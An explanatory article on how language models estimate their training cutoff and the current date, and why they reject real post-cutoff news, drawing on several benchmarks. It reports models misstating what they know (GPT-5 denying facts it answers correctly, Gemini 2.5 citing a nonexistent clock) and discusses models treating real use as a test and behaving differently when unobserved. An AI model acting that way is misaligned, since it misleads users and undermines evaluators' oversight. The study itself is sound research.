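Most commercial models can be tested only through their answers. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions about the news in *LLMLagBench*. They started from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 (about seven for each week) that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024.

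Each model was prompted to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched the correct answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. An algorithm then put each model's scores in date order and divided them into stretches with clearly different averages. A sharp drop from one stretch to the next marks a possible cutoff.

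| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff | Drops in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | October 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | November 2023 | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | November 2023 | August 2024 | January 2024 |
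| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Grok 4 scored about 1.7 out of 2 on events up to late 2024, which confirms xAI's stated cutoff. But when the team asked the model for its cutoff, it gave a date about a year too early. Developers had published cutoffs for 23 of the 35 models compared. Of those 23 models, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer did (two of them by only about a month), six gave the same date, and none gave a later one.

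Publication lag might account for an error of a few months, but gpt-oss-120b was almost three years off. Its answer, September 2021, was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Eight models released in 2024 or 2025, from five developers, gave a date in 2021 at least once. Their training data most likely contained many copies of ChatGPT's statement of its own cutoff, from the web or from example conversations that developers had generated with ChatGPT.

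Models misjudged their cutoffs in both directions, judging by the last drop in their scores. Of the 33 models with dates precise enough to compare, 21 reported a cutoff before that drop and nine reported one after it. The nine included all four Llama models, which repeated Meta's stated cutoff although their scores had last dropped three to nine months earlier.

A model's knowledge can end gradually. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models were first pre-trained on data up to early 2023 and then given a smaller amount of newer text. But at least thirteen models from nine companies had a drop in February 2023, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had all ended a round of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point,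 or the web data that many developers share may have become sparser.

A separate test makes the second explanation somewhat more likely. *NeoQA* (2025) used weekly multiple-choice news quizzes to test GPT-4 Turbo, whose stated cutoff was December 2023. The model's accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, even though these questions came from a different source.

Refusals also complicate the measurement, because a model that answers "I don't know" gets no credit, whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned in post-training to decline questions about later events. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about events after its measured cutoff. Its three dates may agree because it learned in training to decline such questions. gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions about events after its accuracy dropped, and Gemma 3 4B only 13%. Both answered the rest, mostly incorrectly.

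Forecasts offer a way around refusals. Li and colleagues, whose models could not ignore what they knew about past events, measured forecasting error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The error rose by about 0.13 at September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and by about 0.17 at January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question had errors of 0.232 for events before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 for events after them, so the later events were not much harder to predict.

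How a tester words the question can also change the result. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested whether models knew about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Many gave the old arrangement when asked a plain question, but could give the new one when the question named the reform. A tester who asked only plain questions would conclude that these models had never learned of the reform, while one who always named it would overestimate how up to date the answers are for a user who just types in an old address.

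### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

Financial researchers need accurate cutoffs because they test models on historical data. In these backtests, a model predicts a past share price and the researcher compares the prediction with the real price. If the model saw that price in training, the result doesn't show whether it can predict prices. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing dates after the stated cutoff, asking the model what it knows, or telling it to answer as of an earlier date.

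*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three safeguards with a benchmark called FinDendro. It contains 2,226 facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic statistics, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the central bank's interest-rate decisions. One question asks for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offers 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. A second version offers each figure twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess, so the model has to choose a figure and also say whether it knows it or is guessing.

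Many economic figures hardly change from month to month, so a model can often answer correctly by repeating the last figure it knows. The team therefore left out the 47% of numerical facts for which this would have worked. Interest rates stayed the same in 78% of months, so the team gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight in the score. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

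GPT-5 answered correctly for 61% of the facts it claimed not to know, and for 75% of those within the period it had learned about. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" it to the cent. It also answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set, though these two percentages are only roughly comparable because they cover different sets of facts.

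A correct guess doesn't necessarily make the denial false. A person may recognise the right price among four without being sure enough to claim to know it. GPT-5's claims were also informative, since it was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know. It was most cautious about share prices, where it answered 59% correctly and claimed to know 5%. But a researcher who tested GPT-5 only on facts it denied knowing would still be testing its memory.

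Other models overstated how much they knew. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know 48% of the facts and answered 43% of the controlled ones correctly. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, claimed to know 71% and got 36% right, not far above chance.

To find where a model's financial knowledge ended, Qian and colleagues used this threshold:

threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − chance)

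For example, if a model had answered 67% of the questions for 2015 to 2020 correctly, the threshold would be 47%. Its knowledge ends with the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above that threshold. Similarly, its claims end when the share of facts it claims to know falls below half the share for 2015 to 2020.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Stated cutoff |
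|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 gave its training cutoff almost exactly but denied knowing many individual facts. A model can therefore identify when its training data end without being able to identify what it learned from them. The threshold affects some models more than others. With a lower threshold, GPT-4o's claims of knowledge extended six quarters past its actual knowledge instead of one.

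For the last safeguard, the prompt added "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date", with a different date for each question. The share of facts that GPT-5 claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. As instructed, the model claimed not to know the next month's inflation rate, but it still chose the right rate and labelled it a prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims of knowledge instead rose from 37% to 46%, and its accuracy also hardly changed. In earlier experiments, assigning models a cutoff likewise changed what they wrote more than what influenced their answers.

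The largest models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may judge their own knowledge better. The test was also multiple-choice, and models may do better or worse in ordinary conversation, where they can express doubt in their own words.

### Why Llama 3.3 has several cutoffs

Meta states that Llama 3.3's training data ends in December 2023, and the model gives the same date. Pęzik and colleagues name October 2023 as the likely cutoff, although the last drop they detected came in early September. In the financial test, the model's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021, two and a half years before the stated date.

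These dates can all be correct because they describe different things. Meta's date is that of the newest text in the training data, however little of it there was. The news questions concern events that many outlets reported within days, so a model can learn the answers from text written soon afterwards. A monthly exchange rate or closing price appears in far fewer texts, and it may take years before enough of them repeat a particular figure for a model to learn it. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since nobody outside Meta can check how often such figures appear in the training data.

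The two tests also treat uncertainty differently. In the news test, Llama 3.3 could answer "I don't know", and 96% of its responses about events after September 2023 were either that or another evasive reply. Some of the resulting drop in accuracy may come from training to decline. The basic financial question had no such option, so it could detect weak knowledge that the model would otherwise have withheld. Even so, the model's accuracy on that question fell to chance after mid-2021.

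Llama 3.3 claimed to know financial figures up to early 2023, seven quarters past the point where its accuracy collapsed. The gap was still six to seven quarters when Qian and colleagues lowered their thresholds, so it probably isn't a product of the rule they chose. Llama 3.3's error on recent financial figures is the reverse of GPT-5's, because it claims to know things that it never properly learned.

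### Estimating the present date

A model that knows its cutoff still has to work out how long ago that was. People can use the model only after its release, which comes after the cutoff, so the cutoff is a poor guess for today's date, even if it is the latest date the model has read much about.

Let *L* be the time from cutoff to release and *U* the time from release to the conversation. The model's newest training data is then *L* + *U* old. If release comes 6 months after the cutoff and people use the model evenly over the next 12 months, *U* ranges from 0 to 12 months and averages 6. The newest data is then between 6 and 18 months old, and 12 months old on average.

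For a model with a cutoff at the end of December 2025, the best single estimate of the current date is the end of December 2026. This estimate would be off by three months on average and by six at most. If the model instead used its cutoff as the current date, it would be off by 12 months on average and by at least six.

An error about the cutoff carries over into the estimate of the current date. The imaginary model in the publication-lag example placed its cutoff in July 2025 instead of December. If it then added 12 months for release and use, it would estimate July 2026, which is five months too early. It should first move its apparent cutoff later, because its training data covers recent events thinly, and then add the 12 months.

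Claude Fable 5.1 is a real example with a shorter wait before release. In the year between its release on 1 September 2026 and its earliest retirement date, its newest training data will be 2 to 14 months old. The midpoint of that year is the end of February 2027, and eight of the twelve months fall in 2027. If the model had to guess the current year without other information, 2027 would be the better guess, even though its newest training data are from 2026.

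The gap between training cutoff and release varies between models. In the list compiled by Pęzik and colleagues, Grok 3 came out about three months after its stated cutoff, GPT-4o about ten and Llama 3.3 nearly twelve. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates. For several 2026 models, the gap was only two to four months. People may use a model most heavily when it is new, which makes the best estimate of the current date earlier, while a late retirement makes it later. A model can't have read its own release date in pre-training, but it can learn the usual intervals from text about earlier models.

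This estimate is only a starting point for a conversation that gives no hint of the date. If a user of Fable 5.1 attached a report published on 10 February 2027, the model could rule out any earlier date as the current one. If use were spread evenly until 1 September, its best estimate would move from the end of February to late May.

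## How models reject evidence of later events, and how often

A true report of an event after a model's training cutoff conflicts with what the model's weights make probable. The model can accept that time has passed, or it can treat the report as something other than news. Examples of the second response are easy to find, but its frequency is much harder to establish because most fact-checking tests give the same score to a model that lacks information about an event and a model that rejects evidence of it.

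### From the report to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the US government in February 2026, and a search tool adds several current news articles to the context. The articles are dated 2026 and name people in jobs they didn't hold for most of the period the training data covers. A reasoning model writes notes before it answers. In them it may mention the dates, compare the names with those it learned in training, and suggest an explanation for the mismatch. That explanation becomes part of the context and influences every later token, so a model that writes "satire" early in its notes will tend to keep treating the articles as satire.

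At least six explanations fit the same articles. Most of them appear in the reasoning trace excerpts published by the blogger who asked Gemini 3 about the US Department of War in early 2026.

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The report is real and the model's knowledge is old | Most of Gemini 3's final answers |
| Fiction or satire | Asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini 3 wrote that a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president "screams alternate reality or satire" |
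| A forecast | Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it supposed that the user wanted predictions written as news |
| A test | Asked about a talk show that the vice-president had hosted from the White House, it called the search results simulated |
| A trick by the user | Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3, in which the model accused him of faking his evidence |
| A wrong clock | On the question about 2026, it listed "a miscalibrated system clock" among the possibilities |

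The claim that an article is fiction, a test or a trick is much harder to refute than the claim that the clock is wrong, because it can explain anything the article contains, including the date. A wrong clock would explain the date but not the detailed contents. In the talk-show example, Gemini 3 treated the correct date in its prompt as support for the wrong explanation.

Gemini 3 also doubted things that were probably in its training data. Donald Trump and JD Vance won the election in November 2024, and Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Gemini 3's data extends at least that far, it includes the election result but not much of the presidency that followed. Thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff may therefore cause a model to reject true claims about those months, as well as lack information about them.

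Even so, the blogger nearly always got a reasonable answer. In one trace, the model planned to answer as though the search results described current reality and to add a disclaimer only if necessary, which suggests how a model can give the right answer without deciding that the report is true. That is good enough for a question about who holds an office, but not for a task that depends on whether the model believes the report. When Alice Blair asked for edits to her newsletter, the model assumed the newsletter was fiction, and that could have affected which errors it looked for.

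These excerpts are anecdotes. One person chose them because they were striking and published no count of the traces in which nothing odd happened. Google displays summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, so the wording may differ from what the model wrote.

### How much an article should change the estimate

Whether an article ought to convince a model depends heavily on what the model assumed beforehand. Let *H* be the hypothesis that 2026 has come, and *E* the appearance in the context of an article dated 2026. The odds of *H* are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the model has seen the article:

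odds(*H* given *E*) = odds(*H*) × *p*(*E* | *H*) / *p*(*E* | not *H*)

Assume that such an article is ten times as likely to appear if 2026 has come as if it hasn't. People also write stories, forecasts and test material with future dates, which keeps the ratio from being higher. A model that gave 2026 a probability of 1% starts with odds of 1 to 99. The article raises them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A model that started at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which rise to 40 to 1, or about 98%. The first model should still think that 2026 is probably in the future, while the second should be almost certain that it has come.

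To reach 90%, the model that started at 1% would need evidence about 900 times as likely in 2026 as before it. The model that started at 80% would need evidence only 2.25 times as likely. A fairly suspicious model with a sensible starting estimate will therefore accept the date sooner than a trusting model with a bad one.

If a model's training data ended in mid-2025 and it was released six months later, nearly all of its conversations would take place in 2026 or later. An 80% estimate that the year is at least 2026 would therefore be, if anything, too low. An estimate of 1% would fit a model that assumes it is still in its cutoff year.

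More articles strengthen the case that 2026 has come only if they are less likely to appear when the user is playing a trick. If the articles are independent, each one multiplies the odds by ten. But someone who had forged one article to fool the model would probably produce another when the first one failed. The second article is then about as likely if the user is playing a trick as if 2026 has come, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

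| Articles seen | Probability of 2026 if the articles are independent | Probability of 2026 if a trickster would have supplied them all |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |

This is why the evidence Karpathy kept adding had no effect. Evidence from a source he didn't control would have had a ratio well above 1.

The calculation shows what follows from certain assumptions, not what happens inside a model. Nothing in the traces indicates that Gemini 3 stores a probability for each year or updates it by this rule.

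*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a bank of 10,280 invented facts, some of them dated after the model's cutoff. The paper describes these later facts as ones where the model "has no prior to overcome". The weights indeed contain no record that could contradict the events themselves, but a model that assumes the wrong year has a prior about the date, which may be enough to make it reject the report.

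### Why a model might prefer the wrong explanation

Users and researchers have several ideas about why models reject later news. Measurements support only one, that training data describe later years mainly in fiction and forecasts, and those measurements concern verb tenses.

Training data can't contain a true report of an event that happened after the cutoff. Any text in it about later years is a forecast, a schedule, a novel, a thought experiment or a mistake. If a model learns which kinds of text go with which dates, it will learn that a detailed account of a year after its cutoff is not news, which is wrong for the news articles it receives after release.

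The phrase counts by van Adrichem and colleagues fit this idea, because the models' verb tenses changed at about the same year as the tenses in their training data. However, the study also found that OLMo 2 models mostly used the past tense after the name of an event, even when the event came after their cutoff. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one without fiction and forecasts about later years, and compare how many true reports each rejects.

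Another possible explanation is that post-training teaches models to distrust text in their context. Developers train models to notice when a question assumes something untrue, such as why a living person died, and to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document (prompt injection). If a model has no record of an event, a question about it looks the same as a question with a false premise.

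One reader of the Gemini 3 excerpts suggested that training against prompt injection had made the model too suspicious. This is plausible, but nobody has tested whether a version of a model with such training rejects more news than a version of the same model without it.

Exposure to tests in training could also lead models to reject evidence of later events. Test designers often write a date into the prompt, and it may not be the real one. Qian and colleagues told models to assume that it was 31 May 2023, among other dates. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, began their prompts by stating that it was 1 August 2024, then asked models to judge invented news stories, some written by the same model and some by another. A model that saw many such tests in training may take an unexpected date followed by surprising news for another test. Gemini 3 does give this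 explanation in its traces, but they don't show where it learned it.

A model that mistakes ordinary use for a test complicates safety evaluation. Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards, which is useful only if it behaves similarly in both settings. Evaluators therefore watch for remarks in the reasoning trace that a scenario seems artificial, and they trust the result less if they find any. If a model makes the same remarks about real news, they no longer help evaluators tell whether it has recognised a test. A model that treats real people and files as invented may also do things it would otherwise avoid, because it expects no consequences. It might instead behave unusually well because it expects to be graded, but this could end as soon as it got the date right.

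### What a test has to separate

In many fact-checking tests, a model judges whether claims are true or false and is scored on the share it gets right. When the claims are about events after the model's cutoff, this score can't show whether the model disbelieves news of them. The table compares three imaginary models, each given 100 true and 100 false claims about such events.

| Imaginary model | True claims it rejects | False claims it accepts | Accuracy |
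|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 50% |

All three models have the same accuracy, but only the one that rejects everything shows the behaviour Karpathy encountered. Reporting the rates of false rejections and false acceptances separately distinguishes the models. Reporting only one rate would be misleading, because a model can eliminate false acceptances by rejecting everything.

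Letting the models answer "unknown" improves the test further. A model that was forced to guess can now decline, while a model that disbelieves the report will still call it false. The researchers have to count the "unknown" answers separately, as Yao and colleagues did in their study of invented news stories. In one part of that study, three models judged 47 stories written by GPT-4o, all of which contained false claims.

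| Model judging the stories | Correct | Wrong | No verdict | Correct, of all stories | Correct, of verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 9 | 2 | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29 | 8 | 10 | 62% | 78% |
| GLM-4 | 38 | 8 | 1 | 81% | 83% |

GPT-4 Turbo looks much worse than GPT-4o if non-answers count as errors, but it was about as reliable when it gave a verdict. The models that Yao and colleagues tested were also better at confirming true claims than at catching false ones, while general disbelief would produce the opposite pattern. Not all of the stories required knowledge of later events, since they ranged from a victory at the 2024 Australian Open to the late Kobe Bryant rejoining his old basketball team.

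*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used a more elaborate design. The researchers first asked a language model when each of 20 news events took place, whether it knew about the event reliably and which facts it could recall. They kept the eight events that the model appeared not to know, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The model then had to judge 800 invented claims about these events as true, false or uncertain and give a basis for each verdict.

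The final set contained 240 of these false claims. For 122 of them, the model cited general knowledge, for instance that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. For 108, it had no reliable basis for its answer. Nine matched a familiar conspiracy theory, and for one claim the model reported recalling specific facts, although it had seemed to know nothing about the event. A model can therefore correctly answer "false" from common sense, without any knowledge of the event or any doubt that it happened.

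The weakness of this design is that it relies on a model's self-reports of what it knows. The financial test by Qian and colleagues showed that models can often correctly answer questions about facts they report not knowing, so the probe could classify an event as unknown when the model has learned a lot about it.

The dates of the test items also need checking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, and do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

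### Judging later claims from memory

In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected about 6,000 claims from earlier datasets and fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. They asked models to judge each claim true or false, or to answer "unknown". They then compared claims from before 2024 with claims they describe as coming from "after 2025". This later group must date from 2025 itself, because their new claims span 2020 to 2025.

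The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of claims of each kind that a model identifies with how often its verdicts of that kind are right. It also gives the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth.

| Model | F1, before 2024 | F1, 2025 | Correlation, before 2024 | Correlation, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
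| GPT-4o | 70.07% | 48.74% | 0.405 | −0.022 | 7.53% | 29.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.92% | 45.40% | 0.360 | −0.066 | 8.30% | 29.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.39% | 48.54% | 0.332 | 0.003 | 10.81% | 29.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.91% | 64.36% | 0.471 | 0.291 | 5.59% | 9.00% |

Yang and colleagues call GPT-4o's drop from 70.07% to 48.74% a loss of accuracy, but the figures are F1 scores. The later claims postdate GPT-4o's training data, which end in October 2023, but they may not all be new to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers attribute that model's lead partly to its recent release, and if they are right, its training data already covered some of what the claims describe. The comparison used the same two groups of claims for all seven models, whatever their cutoffs.

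GPT-4o's results don't show that it disbelieved the news of 2025. A correlation near zero means that its verdicts contained almost no information about which claims were true, but a model could produce that result by guessing, by rejecting nearly everything or by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4o also answered "unknown" almost four times as often for the later claims, which is the right response to an event it has no record of. If the F1 score treats these answers as errors, part of the drop reflects appropriate caution.

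The rates may also not apply to everyday news. Fact-checking sites choose claims that are already in dispute, so there is some reason for a model to learn to treat them as doubtful. The set of later claims was also fairly small: every "unknown" rate for 2025 is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests 400 claims.

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of a shared dividing date by splitting claims at each model's own cutoff. It used 20,435 Chinese claims from March 2017 to October 2024, about half of them authentic. Models judged the claims without search results or other evidence. Their average accuracy was 77.3% on claims from before the cutoff and 70.4% on later ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 76.2%.

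Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models must have had some basis for judging claims even about events they had never read about. Many hoaxes are implausible, like the one about microchips, and others resemble older hoaxes. This may explain why the models lost only about seven points on average. So a high score on later claims doesn't prove that a model accepts later news, since it may just have learned what rumours look like.

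Guo and colleagues report that small open models tended to label most claims as misinformation, including authentic ones, but their results by subject for one of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B, don't fit that description. The model correctly judged 82.75% of 1,569 claims about culture, of which 1,246 were authentic and 323 were false. It therefore made about 271 errors, so it must have accepted at least 975 of the authentic claims. Its F1 score on this subject, 27.57%, is roughly what a model would get if it accepted almost all the authentic claims and about five in six of the false ones. These results come from prompts with worked examples, and the model may have behaved differently without them.

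In many of the replies that Guo and colleagues examined by hand, the model accepted a false claim. One model confirmed an invented story about a butcher who had killed 12 people, and cited a nonexistent police report. The researchers also took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had fabricated facts and reworded them to say that the event had not happened. GPT-4o still fabricated facts in 93% of its replies, and 57% of its explanations changed to match the new wording. When the researchers turned the claims into questions, only 14% of the replies contained fabrications.

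A test that presents every item as a statement may therefore overestimate how readily a model accepts later news. The tendency to agree with statements is also hard to reconcile with a general disbelief in anything new. Disbelief like Gemini 3's may be limited to particular models, or it may appear mainly when a date or an unfamiliar name draws attention to the time that has passed since the cutoff.

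### Judging later claims with evidence

Karpathy's model was shown evidence, so tests that supply evidence are closer to his case. For one such test, *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 737 world news events from November 2025. A language model wrote 4,392 claims about them, split almost equally into real, fake and ambiguous, and the researchers checked every claim. Ambiguous claims contained something nobody could verify, such as a politician's private motive.

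Each model saw a claim, a short note on the people and organisations involved, and a list of dated headlines with their sources. The list stopped three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. When the list stopped before the event, the evidence settled only 16% of the claims, so "ambiguous" was the right answer for the rest.

The table compares four of the models. The last column gives their accuracy with the shortest list, when the correct answer for most claims was that they were still undecided.

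| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy three days after the event | Accuracy three days before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 73.98% | 74.61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 69.76% | 23.70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | 81.81% | 62.23% |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 77.32% | 80.71% |

All of these events happened after the four models' training data ended. With full evidence, gpt-oss-120b, whose data ended 17 months before the events, did better than GPT-5.2, whose data ended three months before them. This is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that an old cutoff need not prevent a model from using current headlines.

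The note that came with each claim may have helped. One note, for example, described Donald Trump as the current president, which settled one of the facts that Gemini 3 had treated as suspicious. Ordinary users rarely include such a note.

Llama 3.3's 23.70% shows a different fault. At least 60% of all the claims were undecided at that point and the model answered them wrongly, in practice by calling them "real" or "fake". Yet it declined nearly all the later news questions in the test by Pęzik and colleagues. How readily it gives a definite answer evidently depends on whether it has to recall a fact or judge a statement.

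Xu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.2's errors on 1,390 claims that evidence available on the day of the event showed to be fake. The model called 83.24% of them fake, 10.58% ambiguous and three, or 0.22%, real. It returned nothing for 5.97%. The researchers attribute this caution to safety training, though they did not test a version of the model without it.

The written analysis covers only fake claims, so it gives the rate of false acceptance, which is tiny, but not the rate of false rejection. The overall results give a rough idea of the missing rate. With the same evidence, GPT-5.2 judged 76.25% of all claims correctly, which works out to about 73% of the real and ambiguous claims combined. It therefore gave a wrong answer or no answer on roughly 810 of these claims. Some of the errors may be true reports it called fake, and others may be ambiguous claims it treated as settled.

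Models also reject true articles for reasons unrelated to their cutoffs. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models genuine articles from GossipCop, part of a dataset published in 2020. The rate at which DeepSeek-V3.2 misjudged genuine articles as fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and the gap for GPT-5.2 was 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

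Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news made little difference. In the errors Lai read closely, models often treated claims about private lives as unverifiable or entertainment journalism as inherently less credible. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news halved its false rejections of these stories without making it noticeably worse at catching fakes, but the same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2.

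All these articles are years older than the models, so the study doesn't measure how models treat later events. It does show that a test of disbelief needs older articles for comparison, because a model that rejects 20% of true entertainment stories from this year might reject the same share from a decade ago.

The clearest figures for both kinds of error come from *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which studies systems that forecast events from retrieved news. The researchers showed 975 passages, one at a time, to four models, including Claude Sonnet 5. With each passage, they gave the date of the forecast and asked whether the passage was fabricated.

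| Passages | Lowest and highest rate of "fabricated" verdicts | Rate for all four models together |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 92% to 100% | 97.9% |
| Genuine | 20% to 68% | 45.7% |

These models flagged nearly all of the fabricated passages, but they also rejected nearly half of the genuine news. If 20 of 100 passages were fabricated, the models would flag about 20 fabricated passages and 37 genuine ones, so nearly two-thirds of their warnings would be false alarms. If only one passage in 100 were fabricated, about 98% of their warnings would be false alarms.

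The models flagged invented passages about twice as often as genuine ones, so *One Fabrication Is Enough* somewhat overstates its case when it concludes that they can't tell invented news from genuine news after the cutoff. They may have responded to the style of the invented articles, or to how surprising or convenient the events were for the forecast. The question invited them to suspect fabrication, which may have raised both rates. A combined rate also doesn't show how much of the genuine news was later than each model's own training data.

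The models did not act on these suspicions when they made forecasts. According to *One Fabrication Is Enough*, they followed the fabricated article and gave the invented event as a reason for their prediction. A model may call an article fabricated when asked about it and still rely on it for another task. Similarly, the notes in Gemini 3's traces express doubts about the search results, but its answer is still based on them.

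## Telling the model the date and what has happened since

The simplest remedy for these errors is to write the missing information into the context. Some developers supply only the date. Others add the model's cutoff, so the model can work out how much time has passed. In its own apps, Anthropic also adds a rule for handling claims about events after the cutoff and, in a few cases, an account of a particular event. Adding more information leaves fewer errors, but the text takes more work to keep correct.

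### When nobody supplies the date

Models' mistakes about the date are easiest to see when software doesn't send them one. In the forum thread *GPT-4o model says it's October 2023?*, a user of OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, reported that GPT-4o gave the date as October 2023, its stated training cutoff, and at other times as 2021 or March 2024. The user had blamed another company's app and spent five hours looking for the fault. Another forum member recommended that the software insert the date into the system message, adding that this matters for a chatbot that books appointments but not for one that only summarises documents.

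Gemini 2.5 went further and rejected the date when a user supplied it. After the exchange about the script, the user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The model's reasoning listed a typing error as the most likely explanation, and also listed the possibilities that the user really believed this, was testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong date. It did not include the possibility that the model's own date was wrong. The model replied that, according to its "internal system clock and calendar data", the date was 3 April 2024. A language model has no such clock, and Gemini apparently took the day and month from the conversation and the year from its weights.

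Others in the thread had noticed that the same model gave the right date in Google's Gemini app but not in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One explained that the app gives the model tools for looking up the date, while in AI Studio the user has to turn them on. Another objected that the model had given the right date in AI Studio a few days earlier, so Google must have broken something. Either way, the model needed an outside source to get the date right.

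A model that has the date wrong can also waste a user's time on other problems. One member described asking for help with a fault in a company network. The model kept blaming the fault on the machines having the wrong date, and the user looked for the cause there before realising that the model had the date wrong. These are anecdotes, published without the models' full contexts.

### Dates and cutoffs from OpenAI and Google

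OpenAI has sometimes added the missing information itself. A post written on the company's behalf in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* confirms that OpenAI appends a sentence with the knowledge cutoff to the system message for GPT-4o mini. According to the post, without this sentence the model lacks information about its cutoff and makes more mistakes about events from the last year. The post gives no figures. If OpenAI had instead told developers to add the sentence themselves, those who didn't read the documentation might have left it out.

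People run OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on their own computers, so OpenAI can't insert anything into their conversations. The company therefore made the date and training cutoff part of the format in which software passes messages to the model. OpenAI's sample system message gives the cutoff as June 2024 and the current date as 28 June 2025. The software OpenAI recommends for producing this format has a setting for the conversation's start date.

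The cutoff in the sample is the one OpenAI states for the model. But in the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021. Either its context lacked the cutoff line or the model didn't use it.

The cutoff stated in a system prompt can also be wrong. A user in the forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024 and cited its system prompt as the source. It refused to "state reliably" any later facts. Another user got it to recount news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. If both users are right, one incorrect line made the model disclaim about a year of events covered by its training data. June 2024 is also the cutoff of gpt-oss, so someone may have copied the line from an older model, but that is a guess.

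According to the same thread, OpenAI adds the cutoff and the current date to every request, even when the developer has written a separate system prompt. Developers who test models have complained about this, for instance in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. Because the added date changes, a test run in March and repeated in November uses a slightly different prompt each time. The added date may also contradict a prompt that asks the model to answer as of a past date.

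Google leaves more of this to developers. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the cutoff for the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, so the model's cutoff was more than nine months old when Karpathy argued with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model, Google suggests sentences for developers to paste into their instructions. One gives the cutoff as January 2025. Another is an instruction to follow the supplied date when writing search queries, and it ends with "Remember it is 2025 this year."

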